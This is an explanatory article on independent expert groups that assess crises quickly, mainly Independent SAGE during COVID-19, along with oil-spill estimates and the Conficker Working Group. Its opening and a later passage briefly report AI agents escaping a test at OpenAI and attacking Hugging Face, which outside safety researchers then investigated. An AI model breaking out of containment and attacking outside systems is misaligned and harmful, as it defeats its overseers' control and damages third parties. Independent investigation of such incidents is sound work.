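# Ad hoc independent expert groups as rapid assessors in technological crises

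## What are ad hoc independent expert groups, and why do they form in a crisis?

An ad hoc independent expert group forms for one crisis, or turns to it at short notice, and its members do not answer to the organisation whose conduct or advice they assess. It usually publishes a rapid assessment, which is a judgement on what is happening, or what happened, made in days or weeks while evidence is still arriving. For example, when BP's well under the Deepwater Horizon rig leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, scientists outside the company and the government published their own figures for the leak. From May 2020 Independent SAGE, a group of UK scientists outside government, published its own advice on COVID-19. In August 2026 three outside researchers reported on an incident in which AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps to finish a task) had escaped from a test at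 OpenAI and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

Governments already have committees, inspectors and inquiries for emergencies, so it needs some explaining why outsiders should add another body.

### Committees, accident investigators and campaigners

The official body most similar to an ad hoc independent expert group is the scientific advisory committee. In the UK this is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies* (Whitty and Collet-Fenson, 2021) explains that SAGE has no standing membership and that officials choose its participants afresh for each emergency. SAGE is therefore also ad hoc, and many of its participants hold university posts. It differs from an ad hoc independent expert group because the government it advises also convenes it and can stand it down.

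In *Bespoke science*, Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2025) compared how six governments took advice during the pandemic. They argue that governments favour temporary committees because they can pick the members, set the remit and dissolve the body when it becomes awkward. Their clearest example is Poland, where the prime minister created a Medical Council in November 2020 and could dismiss its members at will. When several members resigned in January 2022 over official tolerance of anti-vaccine rhetoric, the government disbanded the council and replaced it at once. Koppl and colleagues concede that exploratory case studies are weak evidence about causes, and a government may also set up a new committee because it needs new skills. But the Polish case does show that an ad hoc group can still answer to the government that created it.

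A statutory accident investigator is independent and has legal powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, can demand records, examine the wreckage and publish its own conclusions, but its full reports commonly take a year or more. An ad hoc independent expert group is usually quicker but has no legal powers, so it works with public information or whatever the responsible organisation agrees to show it.

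A permanent campaign group also stands outside government, but it exists before and after the crisis and has a settled aim that the crisis gives it a chance to advance. This distinction is the hardest to draw. The *Daily Mail* called Independent SAGE a "left wing cabal" the day after it formed, according to *Normal Island*, a study of UK public health debate. Any group that recommends policies will look like a campaign to people who dislike them, whatever its members' motives.

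### Why a gap opens

Decisions in a crisis often cannot wait for the evidence. SAGE held its first, "precautionary" meeting on the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, and its minutes left open whether it would need to meet again. By the end of March it had met twenty-one times, as *Science and policy in extremis* recounts. Official advisers gained access to public health data only from 6 March, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The covid-19 pandemic*, and the first lockdown began on 23 March. Ordinary scientific checking is much slower. Whitty and Collet-Fenson give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid. The team running the trial announced in June 2020 that it cut deaths, but the peer-reviewed paper did not appear until February 2021, long after doctors had changed their practice. Someone has to judge the unfinished evidence in the meantime, and people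 outside official bodies can do this too.

Official advice may also be secret, or the public may not trust it. The MPs on the committee found that when the UK government took its most important early decisions on COVID-19, neither the evidence it was receiving nor the names of its advisers were public. Ministers said at the time that they were "following the science". One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) objected that this slogan hides the difference between advising and deciding, since elected politicians have to weigh the science against many other considerations. Outsiders could not see the advice, so they could not tell which part of a decision came from the scientists. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) records that the official inquiry later recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly.

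The Gulf oil spill is a starker example of secrecy. According to PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010), scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked in late April or early May 2010 to publish their worst-case estimates of the leak, and the White House budget office refused.

In a technological crisis, the organisation that knows most may be the one at fault, a difficulty that pandemics mostly lack. BP controlled the cameras at its leaking well. Inside Science reported that outside scientists at first had only a 30-second video clip, which BP posted on 12 May, about three weeks after the explosion. OpenAI was in the same position when its agents hacked Hugging Face. It published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked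 Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders were two staff members of METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, and one from Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A reader commenting on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought the terms far too restrictive and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

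None of this proves that outside groups help. Whitty and Collet-Fenson argue that giving ministers and the public several versions of the science and asking them to choose "leads to chaos". They prefer a single agreed version with suitable cautions, though they admit this risks groupthink. Whitty was England's Chief Medical Officer and co-chaired SAGE, so he was partly defending his own system. Still, he and Collet-Fenson say outside critics usefully challenged official assumptions and had more influence when they brought data and analysis.

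### Post-normal science

*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) sets out the best-known theory of such situations, in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Funtowicz and Ravetz called the science that such problems need "post-normal", in contrast to "normal" science, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for the routine puzzle-solving that occupies most scientists most of the time.

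Funtowicz and Ravetz classify problems by uncertainty about the system and by decision stakes, meaning all the costs, benefits and values that depend on the outcome. Where both are low, applied science is enough, and specialists check the answer that standard methods give. Where either is moderate, the problem calls for professional consultancy, the kind of judgement that a surgeon or a senior engineer exercises. Where either is high, the problem is post-normal, and Funtowicz and Ravetz hold that specialists can no longer assure the quality of the science by themselves. That task needs an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue. These people bring "extended facts", which include anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official documents. For example, local citizens were the first to notice a pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease, a tick-borne illness.

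A problem with little scientific uncertainty can still become post-normal if the stakes of the decision are high. Funtowicz and Ravetz note that the results of applied research are often private "corporate know-how". Once such results bear on public policy, people may dispute who has the right to see them, and journalists, lawyers and pressure groups join in assessing the work. This fits an industrial accident or an AI incident rather well.

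In March 2020, both authors and seven colleagues applied the idea to the pandemic in *Post-Normal Pandemics* (Waltner-Toews, Biggeri and colleagues, 2020). They listed what nobody yet knew, including how many people had the virus and how much people without symptoms spread it. They complained that the models behind government action produced precise numbers only by leaving out the uncertainty. They also argued that better data would not settle everything, because data cannot determine who should bear which sacrifice.

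The theory explains well why outsiders claim a say, but it gives weaker support to groups made up of professors. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted to bring in people with local knowledge and something to lose, whereas a panel of eminent epidemiologists is made up of specialists. Such a panel seems closer to a second opinion, which they place under professional consultancy. A patient may ask another doctor without doubting the first one's competence or honesty, and two safety engineers would rarely produce the same hazard analysis of a complex plant. Funtowicz and Ravetz say that disagreement between experts at this level is inevitable and healthy.

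Funtowicz and Ravetz address the objection that people outside the profession may lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own. They reply that official experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they do not notice. That is fair, but it gives no way to tell which outsiders to believe. The examples do not help much either. Ravetz, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science for a Proper Recovery*, recalls that the theory was inspired by cases in which the locals were right and the established experts wrong, such as Lyme disease and the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State. Local alarms that came to nothing would not have inspired the theory, so these cases cannot show how often locals are right.

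### Three types of group

Three types cover most of the ground.

- **Shadow advisers** set themselves up beside an official committee and answer the same questions in public. Independent SAGE is the clearest example.
- **Professional response groups** bring the members of one profession to bear on a crisis, as the COVID-19 Actuaries Response Group did when it examined the order in which the UK offered vaccines.
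- **Volunteer open-source investigators** establish facts from material that anyone can obtain. Bellingcat, which pieces events together from online videos and satellite images, is the best known.

| | Shadow advisers | Professional response groups | Volunteer open-source investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Senior academics, often from several disciplines | Practitioners of one profession | Self-selected volunteers, often around a small core of staff |
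| Data | Published statistics and research | Published data, sometimes with access through professional contacts | Videos, satellite images, public databases, web archives |
| Speed | Days to weeks, repeated as the crisis goes on | Days to weeks | Hours for one fact, months for a full case |
| Audience | The public, the press and ministers | Fellow professionals and policymakers | The public, journalists and sometimes courts |

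The types overlap, and some bodies, such as METR, are permanent organisations that turned to a particular crisis at short notice. METR's work on the OpenAI incident most resembles that of the professional response groups, since METR brought specialist skill and depended on OpenAI for access.

### Estimating, attributing and recommending

Groups of every type estimate quantities, such as the size of a leak; attribute causes, such as who fired a missile or why a machine failed; and recommend policies. They often combine these tasks in a single document.

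An estimate is the easiest to check, because a better measurement may come later. The Gulf spill is an unusually clear example. The first official figure was 1,000 barrels of oil a day, and government scientists then raised it to 5,000. John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that studies satellite images, estimated 5,000 to 20,000 on 27 April, and Ian MacDonald of Florida State University estimated 26,500 on 1 May. Both worked from the appearance of the oil on the surface (Borkowski, 2010). Steve Wereley of Purdue University then analysed video of the leak itself and got a figure close to BP's worst case of 60,000, according to Discover's *Scientists Say Gulf Spill Is Way Worse Than Estimated*.

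The government set up its own Flow Rate Technical Group, which announced an estimate of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day on 27 May. The Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010) called the figure independent, although the group's chair ran a government agency. It also said that one team's data allowed for higher rates. Inside Science attributed the gap between the group's figures and the outsiders' to the group's better data. The department's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* reports that, after engineers had capped the well and taken pressure readings, official scientists concluded that it had been leaking 62,000 barrels a day at the start. The department's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* gives the uncertainty of the government's final estimate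 as about 10 percent. Compared with the 62,000 figure, the government's estimate of 5,000 was too low by a factor of twelve, MacDonald's was too low by a factor of more than two, and Wereley's was nearly right. One spill cannot show that outsiders usually estimate better.

A claim about cause is harder to check. Later evidence can confirm or refute it, as when a laboratory isolates a microbe or investigators recover a broken part. But that evidence may never appear, particularly when the party under suspicion holds it. An event may also have several causes, so two groups can each be right about part of it. Why OpenAI's agents acted as they did is a question about cause, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

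Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had chosen differently, yet that outcome matters most for a policy recommendation. The UK's official Covid-19 inquiry faced this problem even after years of work and with far more evidence than any rapid assessment could use. Its November 2025 announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), states that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The report's executive summary said that modelling had "established" this. After the UK's statistics regulator queried the wording, Connah (2026), replying for the Inquiry, accepted that "established" was too definitive. The main text says only that the earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. Six years after the first wave, the figure is still a model estimate. Even a perfect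 model would not settle how to weigh those deaths against lost schooling or lost work, which is a matter of values.

It is fair to score an estimate against the later measurement, with some allowance for the data the group had at the time. An attribution can be scored too, though often only provisionally and after a long wait. A recommendation is more fairly judged by whether its reasoning was sound given what the group knew, and whether the forecasts inside it came true. For example, later data can test the forecast of infections in a call for an earlier lockdown, but can't test its judgement about acceptable harm in the same way.

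Ranking these groups against each other is misleading because they do different tasks. Shadow advisers mostly make recommendations, while open-source investigators mostly work out who or what was responsible. An investigator whose main finding a court later upholds will seem more reliable than an adviser whose government ignored the advice, though the difference may come entirely from the task.

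## What did Independent SAGE do, and how well did its advice hold up?

Independent SAGE kept publishing advice until December 2023. Its recommendations often rested on forecasts that can be checked against later events. The government eventually released SAGE's minutes, so the official advisers' advice can be checked in the same way.

### The dispute over SAGE's secrecy

The secrecy around SAGE's advice and membership in early 2020 followed normal practice. Officials had previously published SAGE's papers only after an emergency ended, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser and SAGE's co-chair, said he withheld members' names on security advice, to protect them. A July 2020 article from CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes how the pressure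 on him grew.

On 24 April the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had been attending SAGE's meetings. Downing Street replied that he had not taken part in the discussions. According to The BMJ's *Covid-19*, Vallance said three days later that he could not rule out Cummings giving the prime minister his own opinion.

The news prompted Sir David King to convene a rival body with The Citizens, a nonprofit that the journalist Carole Cadwalladr had founded in late 2019. King had held Vallance's job under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, and had advised ministers during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Concern about secrecy was probably not his only motive, since he told *The Times* that the idea began to form in February, when he saw Britain departing from the World Health Organization's advice to test as widely as possible.

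The new group met in public for the first time on 4 May 2020. The government named most of SAGE's members on the same day, according to Research Professional News' *‘Independent Sage’ aims to show scientists can provide advice*. King doubted that this was a coincidence, but Deenan Pillay, a virologist who later chaired the group, declined to take credit for the timing. The government published SAGE's advice regularly from 29 May and had released 684 SAGE papers and minutes by the end of April 2021. Vallance told a House of Lords committee that "we definitely made a mistake early on" in not publishing faster.

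### Members, money and working methods

Independent SAGE had between 12 and 14 members for most of its first two years. They were unpaid and included specialists in virology, public health, mathematics, intensive care and psychology. A behavioural advisory group joined them in June 2020. In late 2021, six of the advisory group's seven members also sat on SPI-B, the official SAGE's subgroup for behavioural science.

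The members met online every Thursday evening and chose their subjects by consensus. When the government stopped its daily press conferences in late June 2020, they began a live briefing every Friday, after that day's official figures came out. One of the mathematicians went through the latest data, and the panel then took questions from journalists and the public. According to its *About* page, Independent SAGE had produced 62 reports and held 139 briefings by the end of 2023. The group also says there that it did no modelling of its own and most often drew on SPI-M, SAGE's modelling subgroup. The members therefore offered a separate interpretation of largely official evidence.

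The Citizens ran Independent SAGE's live streams, website and social media accounts. Clarke, in *Covid-19’s rebel scientists* (2021), reports that a fundraiser raised about £40,000 from 1,600 donors, and that The Citizens had large grants from bodies such as Luminate, the investment company of eBay's founder. Independent SAGE and The Citizens both say that The Citizens had no influence over the scientific advice.

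### SAGE's record before the first lockdown

Independent SAGE did not yet exist when the UK made its most consequential decisions, so only SAGE has a record of advice from those weeks. In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, Evans (2021), a sociologist at Cardiff University, compared the minutes of SAGE's 18 meetings between 22 January and 23 March 2020 with the case numbers at the time and with what ministers said at ten press conferences and briefings.

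| Date in 2020 | Confirmed UK cases | SAGE's position |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 13 | More modelling is unlikely to change the conclusions soon |
| 3 March | 51 | Sustained transmission in the UK is highly likely |
| 5 March | 114 | No scientific grounds yet for moving beyond containment |
| 10 March | 373 | The true number of cases is probably 5,000 to 10,000; the UK is 4 to 5 weeks behind Italy |
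| 13 March | 797 | There are more cases than expected; households with symptoms should isolate as soon as practical |
| 16 March | 1,543 | More social distancing is needed as soon as possible |
| 23 March | 6,650 | People need to cut their contacts further; the prime minister announces a lockdown |

Evans explains the delay with the sociologist Trevor Pinch's idea of "externality", which is roughly how far a claim goes beyond the raw observation. Few would dispute a report that 51 people have tested positive, which has low externality, but a forecast of how the virus will spread through the country has high externality and needs much more data. SAGE's modellers had warned on 3 February that good forecasts would not be available until weeks after the virus began spreading widely. Evans argues that SAGE and the government nevertheless waited for more certainty than they could get in time.

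Evans puts most of the blame on ministers. He thinks they should have asked SAGE for the range of opinion and for the risks of acting too early or too late. SAGE did describe some of the risks. Its worst case on 27 February was that 80 percent of the population would catch the virus and 1 percent of those would die, which Evans calculates as 480,000 deaths. SAGE also told ministers that choosing between strict early measures and gradual ones was a political decision. Evans used only published documents, so he cannot show what Vallance and Chris Whitty told ministers in private.

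SAGE also made errors that better questions from ministers might not have prevented. Between 10 and 16 March, the number of confirmed UK cases doubled about every three days. On 10 March SAGE thought the UK was four to five weeks behind Italy, but Evans's figures suggest about two. The UK had 6,650 confirmed cases on 23 March, a level Italy had passed between 5 and 10 March. The comparison is rough, because confirmed totals depend on how many people each country tests. SAGE's leading members later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, according to the BBC.

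Kit Yates, a mathematician in Independent SAGE, says in *The Lack of Transparency about COVID Science Will have Cost Lives* that SAGE overestimated the doubling time, which may have kept the government on the wrong strategy for too long. Yates argues that outsiders would probably have caught the mistake if the minutes had been public. This is reasonable, since anyone with the case figures could have checked the doubling time, but nobody can know whether ministers would have listened.

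### Independent SAGE's advice, claim by claim

Independent SAGE published its first major advice on schools on 22 May 2020, when it opposed the government's plan to reopen them on 1 June. It argued that waiting two more weeks might halve children's risk of infection and would allow time to set up contact tracing. SAGE could not make such a recommendation on its own initiative, because it answered only ministers' questions. Infections kept falling, and by the end of June the UK was recording fewer than 1,000 new cases a day, so the premise that a later date would be safer was sound. But infections fell even though some schools had reopened on 1 June, so reopening then did not set off a new wave. Case numbers are not enough to judge whether a lower risk was worth two more weeks out of school.

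In July 2020 Independent SAGE urged the government to aim for "zero Covid", meaning to suppress the virus until it stopped circulating in the UK. Its report warned of "many thousands of further deaths" over the next nine months. Independent SAGE was right about the danger of a second wave, in which about 70,000 people died. The government's own advisers were right about it too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* records that the government eased most restrictions in England on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk.

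Whether elimination would have worked is much less clear. The group conceded in its report that smallpox was the only infectious disease anyone had wiped out. Michie, West and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, argue that countries that pursued elimination had better health and economic results than the UK, and they blame China's later troubles on its vaccination programme. Susan Michie and Robert West each belonged to Independent SAGE or its behavioural group. Supporters of elimination often cite New Zealand, but the UK already had more than 280,000 confirmed cases by early July 2020 and would have had to start from there. The Inquiry's criticism of that autumn concerns a more conventional measure, a brief "circuit breaker" lockdown.

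SAGE advised a circuit breaker in September 2020, and ministers declined. Independent SAGE called that month for immediate action to avoid a second national lockdown, and in October for a set of earlier restrictions, but Clarke notes that it called for a circuit breaker only after SAGE had. A second lockdown began in England on 5 November. The Inquiry found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened it or perhaps avoided it.

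At the end of December 2020, as the more transmissible Alpha variant spread, Independent SAGE called for an immediate national lockdown. Christina Pagel, one of its mathematicians, warned that the health service could collapse within weeks. The prime minister announced a third lockdown on 4 January. The Inquiry later found that all four UK governments had failed to act on Alpha until infections reached critical levels, so the call was well founded. Because the lockdown followed within days, the forecast of collapse cannot be tested.

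The two bodies gave similar advice on masks, but with different degrees of caution. In early June 2020 SAGE strongly recommended extra precautions, including face coverings, wherever people could not keep two metres apart. It marked this advice "medium confidence", so readers could see how firm the evidence was. In July Independent SAGE supported making face coverings compulsory. Its members thought a trial measuring how far masks protect other people could not produce an answer in time, so they relied on other kinds of study. They also favoured better ventilation of public buildings over closing them. Other rules changed during the same months, so the effect of masks or ventilation can't be isolated in the national case figures.

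Critics most often cite a forecast from July 2021. Members of Independent SAGE signed a letter in the *Lancet* that called the plan to lift England's last restrictions on 19 July "a dangerous and unethical experiment". They highlighted the health secretary's statement that cases could rise to 100,000 a day. According to Clarke, cases peaked at around 45,000.

That figure came from the government, so the error was as much the health secretary's as Independent SAGE's. The group replied that people had been more careful than the rules required, and that infections and deaths were still much higher than in almost all the European countries that had rejected this approach. They may be right, but the same defence could be made for nearly any forecast that turned out too high. The warning would have been easier to judge if the group had specified how much social mixing would produce 100,000 cases.

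SPI-M's work does not settle the matter either. SPI-M projected infections after reopening under several assumptions about people's behaviour. As Michie and colleagues point out, it did not model keeping the remaining restrictions, apparently because nobody asked it to. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much harm the reopening caused.

The letter's wider complaint that the government was gambling has held up better. The Inquiry concluded that the government's approach in the second half of 2021 carried some risk, and that the results would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been weaker or the Omicron variant as severe as earlier ones. The government was lucky that Omicron was less severe, but more than 30,000 people in the UK still died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

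In his written statement to the Inquiry, *Rule 9 Request to Professor Martin McKee*, McKee says that he and his fellow members looked back over Independent SAGE's advice and found no substantive issue on which they had departed from SAGE. The exception he gives is that he thought another official body, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), was too slow to recommend vaccines for children. He adds that Independent SAGE could choose its own questions, which SAGE could not. If the two groups did mostly agree, the accuracy of Independent SAGE's advice is little evidence of whether outsiders judge better than insiders.

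### The critics' case and the members' replies

Many of the complaints concern the name. Vallance has said he warned the group that it would cause confusion, and it did within weeks. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, mistakenly tweeted that SAGE had found 1 June too soon to open schools. The report was Independent SAGE's, and she later deleted the tweet. Broadcasters made the same mistake when introducing members. James Wilsdon, who studies research policy and otherwise praised the group's communication, told Clarke that the name made it seem more authoritative than it was. King answered that the members never saw themselves as rivals to SAGE and wanted to supplement its advice. That doesn't really answer the objection, because a group that only wanted to supplement SAGE could have picked a different name.

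Critics also accused the members of presenting advocacy as science. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argued that scientists can assess the harms and benefits of a policy but cannot conclude what people should do unless the answer is obvious. Pillay said he had held much the same view until the pandemic changed his mind. The members later accepted that they had acted as "issue advocates", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who press for a particular policy. They argued that every adviser brings values to the work and that theirs were at least open. Advocacy seems easier to defend when the audience knows about it, and the group's name and its promise of "robust, unbiased advice" did not make its advocacy obvious.

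The group's own emails are the clearest evidence that it narrowed its range of views. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health and a founding member, thought the evidence for compulsory face coverings and mass testing was too weak. She asked to add a note of dissent to the reports on both, as contributors to international climate assessments can. Other members refused. Pillay wrote in September 2020 that minority reports "will significantly reduce our impact", and described the group as "generally similar-minded experts". That month the group did not renew Pollock's membership. The group's statement to Clarke defended the general approach, pointing out that the tobacco-style tactic of stressing complexity has helped food, alcohol and gambling companies to delay regulation.

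SAGE also aimed at consensus, and Yates complains that its minutes were too brief to show the arguments behind that consensus. But its modelling subgroup, SPI-M, sometimes recorded disagreements among its members, as in a February 2020 paper on whether the virus was already spreading steadily in the UK. Independent SAGE had formed to open up the scientific debate, but it kept a disagreement of its own out of its reports. Its members have since acknowledged the risk of groupthink and said they tried to reduce it by inviting outside experts to their briefings. Because the group chose whom to invite, this was a weaker check than a published dissent.

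Independent SAGE's partnership with The Citizens, an organisation it depended on, also caused trouble. In 2021 The Citizens posted a promotional video for the group with doctored footage suggesting that Boris Johnson, Whitty and Vallance had nothing to say about the pandemic, and removed it after complaints. It also tweeted a list of JCVI members and invited people to ask them whether they thought long COVID was "in the mind", which one senior scientist called an invitation to harassment. The Citizens said that critics had wilfully misread the tweet. Independent SAGE's members did not write either post.

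At the Inquiry, Vallance also said he found it "slightly odd" that members of an official committee should join a body set up to challenge it. Yates replied that the group existed to communicate science openly and had never set out to challenge SAGE's advice. Vallance described a "chilling effect", in which scientists became reluctant to bring material to SAGE or its subgroups. He attributed this partly to the publication of SAGE's minutes, so it cannot count wholly against Independent SAGE, but it may be a real drawback of openness.

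### Who wrote the evaluations

Members of Independent SAGE wrote much of the favourable literature about it. *Independent SAGE as an example of effective public dialogue on scientific research* (Greenhalgh, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Protocols*) has 14 authors, 13 of whom appear on the group's own list of members. McKee and 20 co-authors, all current or former members, wrote the main account of its first year. Praise from partners needs similar caution. The Citizens' *Independent SAGE* quotes Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *BMJ*, calling the group "a vital part of the UK's response". Godlee had chaired one of the group's sessions, and the *BMJ* had worked with the group on two events.

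*Independent SAGE can be judged on its successes* (Watterson, 2021), a letter to the *BMJ* from a self-described external observer, praised the reports as useful syntheses of research. The fullest evaluation by someone outside the group is an article by Clarke, a freelance journalist. It is fairly critical, although it appeared in the *BMJ*, which has ties to Independent SAGE.

*COVID-19 advocacy bias in the BMJ* (2024) compared how often the *BMJ* published the leaders of Independent SAGE and of a related campaign, before and during the pandemic, with how often it published several other groups, including leading members of SAGE and British signatories of a declaration against lockdowns. It concluded that the journal had "massively promoted" one set of views, mainly through short opinion pieces and analyses. However, demand for public health specialists naturally rose in the pandemic, and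 publication counts don't show that what these leaders wrote was wrong.

### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had legal powers to obtain documents and testimony, and it answers to neither SAGE nor Independent SAGE. Its findings on scientific advice are reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The Inquiry found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme pace, but it also found weaknesses that Independent SAGE's members had complained about for years. SAGE recruited through existing networks and had no process for ensuring a broad enough range of expertise. Ministers did not tell it clearly what they were trying to achieve. SAGE's participants did not believe that politicians would accept a lockdown, so they did not model one until mid-March 2020.

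This partly supports Evans, who blamed the way ministers framed the problem. But it also suggests the scientists limited themselves by guessing at what was politically possible. McKee told the Inquiry that, as he understood it, the idea of modelling a lockdown came from the modellers, not the government.

The Inquiry found that repeating "following the science" gave a misleading impression that ministers were acting on SAGE's advice alone. The economic and social advice was much less transparent than the scientific advice, so the public could not see what else ministers were considering. The Inquiry thought this may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts received.

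It recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) broadly agreed, but would leave the government of the day to weigh the risks of publishing, so a future government could still keep its advice private for a time. On the proposed register of experts, which would be open to applications, the government promised only to explore the options for open calls, because of the work involved in handling them.

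Neither the Inquiry's short summary nor its published findings on scientific advice mention Independent SAGE. To address narrow advice, the Inquiry recommends bringing more people into SAGE. An earlier joint inquiry by two parliamentary committees came closer to endorsing outside scrutiny. It criticised the lack of meaningful challenge to official advice and asked the government and SAGE to arrange stronger challenge from external experts.

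### Influence on policy

Independent SAGE reached a large audience. By October 2021 it had more than 85,000 media citations and 160,000 Twitter followers, and each briefing drew a live audience of under 2,000 and another 10,000 to 20,000 viewers afterwards. Pollock credited much of this reach to a media operation run by King's son, a public relations executive. Pagel thought other scientists' reluctance to speak to the press also helped.

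It is harder to show that the group changed what governments did. The strongest example is its campaign for openness, since the names of SAGE's members and its papers and minutes all came out in the spring of 2020. But the government had released some of the papers on 20 March, before the group existed, and the *Guardian*'s story had already put ministers under heavy pressure. According to the CRASSH article, the group probably added to that pressure, but nobody could pinpoint the cause.

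The UK government never publicly considered zero Covid. The idea gained more support in Scotland, and The Citizens lists Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister, among those who found Independent SAGE a trusted source. Scotland did ease restrictions more gradually in the summer of 2020, but its government had its own advisers, so the timing is weak evidence that Independent SAGE influenced the decision. Pagel told Clarke that the politicians who took up the group's recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power".

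Wilsdon suggested that by arguing for stronger measures than SAGE would, the group may have shifted the whole debate towards lockdown. No one has tested this, and it would be difficult to separate the group's influence from that of rising case numbers and SAGE's own warnings. The members described their effect on the Westminster government as indirect at best, and thought they had done better with local and devolved governments. The most concrete effect they claim is that many schools used their May 2020 report to delay reopening, which someone could check by asking the schools.

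## How do professional response groups work with the organisations they depend on?

Professional response groups usually depend on cooperation with the organisations that hold the data, whereas Independent SAGE worked mostly from published figures and criticised the government in public. Members of professional groups share a profession with people inside those organisations, who give them access because they know and trust them. The groups can get access within days this way, but the relationship also gives them reasons to keep secrets and to soften their criticism of their partners.

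Cybersecurity has the best-documented cases. Private companies run much of the internet, so in an emergency the people who can act often work for competing firms in different countries.

### How the Conficker Working Group blocked the worm

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix about four weeks earlier, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Infected machines were set up to receive instructions, so Conficker's unknown author could potentially control millions of them as a network, known as a botnet.

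Defenders normally disabled a botnet by finding the few dozen web addresses from which its machines fetched instructions. Conficker's author avoided this by making every infected machine calculate a new list of 250 random-looking addresses each day and try them every three hours. The author needed to register only one address on the day's list and put new instructions there. Encryption stopped anyone else who registered an address from giving the machines instructions.

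Researchers worked out the formula fairly easily, so they could also calculate future lists. They then had to obtain every address before the author did. The security firm FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008, but could not afford to continue after about two weeks.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes how the defenders organised. Early on, individual researchers registered addresses by hand. On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, a security research group, set up an email list for a small circle who nearly all knew each other. Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry that manages addresses ending in .biz, to block the ones Conficker would use. Neustar then asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's address system, to waive its registration fees.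 ICANN agreed, although it had never received such a request. Researchers, registries and ICANN staff then met at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, which many members regard as the group's real beginning. The group had already registered every Conficker address for the next ten days when Microsoft announced its formation on 12 February.

The group pointed these addresses at its own servers, called sinkholes. When an infected computer tried to fetch instructions, it reached a sinkhole, which recorded where the request came from. This gave the group a running count of infections. Many members were commercial rivals, so they moved the pooled data to Georgia Tech, a university they regarded as neutral, and some companies restricted how others could use the data they had contributed.

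The author was evidently watching, and new versions of the worm made the job harder.

| Version | First detected | Addresses generated per day | Address endings, such as .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C | Late February to early March 2009 | 50,000, of which each machine tried 500 | 116 |

Version C would start using its longer list on 1 April, and most of the domain endings added to it belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to help. ICANN contacted them with the details it had, and one registry accused ICANN of making threats. A few replied that their country's rules forbade what the group wanted, but the vast majority cooperated.

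The members also made mistakes. On 10 and 17 March they failed to register two addresses (another passage of the report gives three), and more machines running the older versions upgraded to C. Nearly a million upgraded in all. On 1 April the group blocked every address and nothing happened, although television and newspapers had predicted a disaster. A week later the author sent out a new version through the machines running C, which could pass updates directly to each other. The new version installed software that frightened people into buying fake virus protection.

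If each machine running version C picked its 500 addresses at random from the long list, one address left unblocked would reach only about 1 percent of those machines in a day. Machines running A or B tried their whole list, so one unblocked address could have reached almost all of them. This helps explain why many members thought blocking the older versions mattered more.

### What the members counted as success and failure

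The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, who reviewed the draft, and the core members helped write the recommendations. The report is therefore close to a self-assessment, though several interviewees insisted that it include the failures.

They saw their biggest success as keeping the worm's author from taking control of the botnet. All but one called the effort a full or qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. Nobody knows what attack the author had planned, if any, so it is hard to test whether the effort prevented one. The Rendon Group notes that the author did not seem to try very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity. The responders' blocking record is stronger evidence, since they had blocked several million addresses by the time of the report and knew of no errors except those in March.

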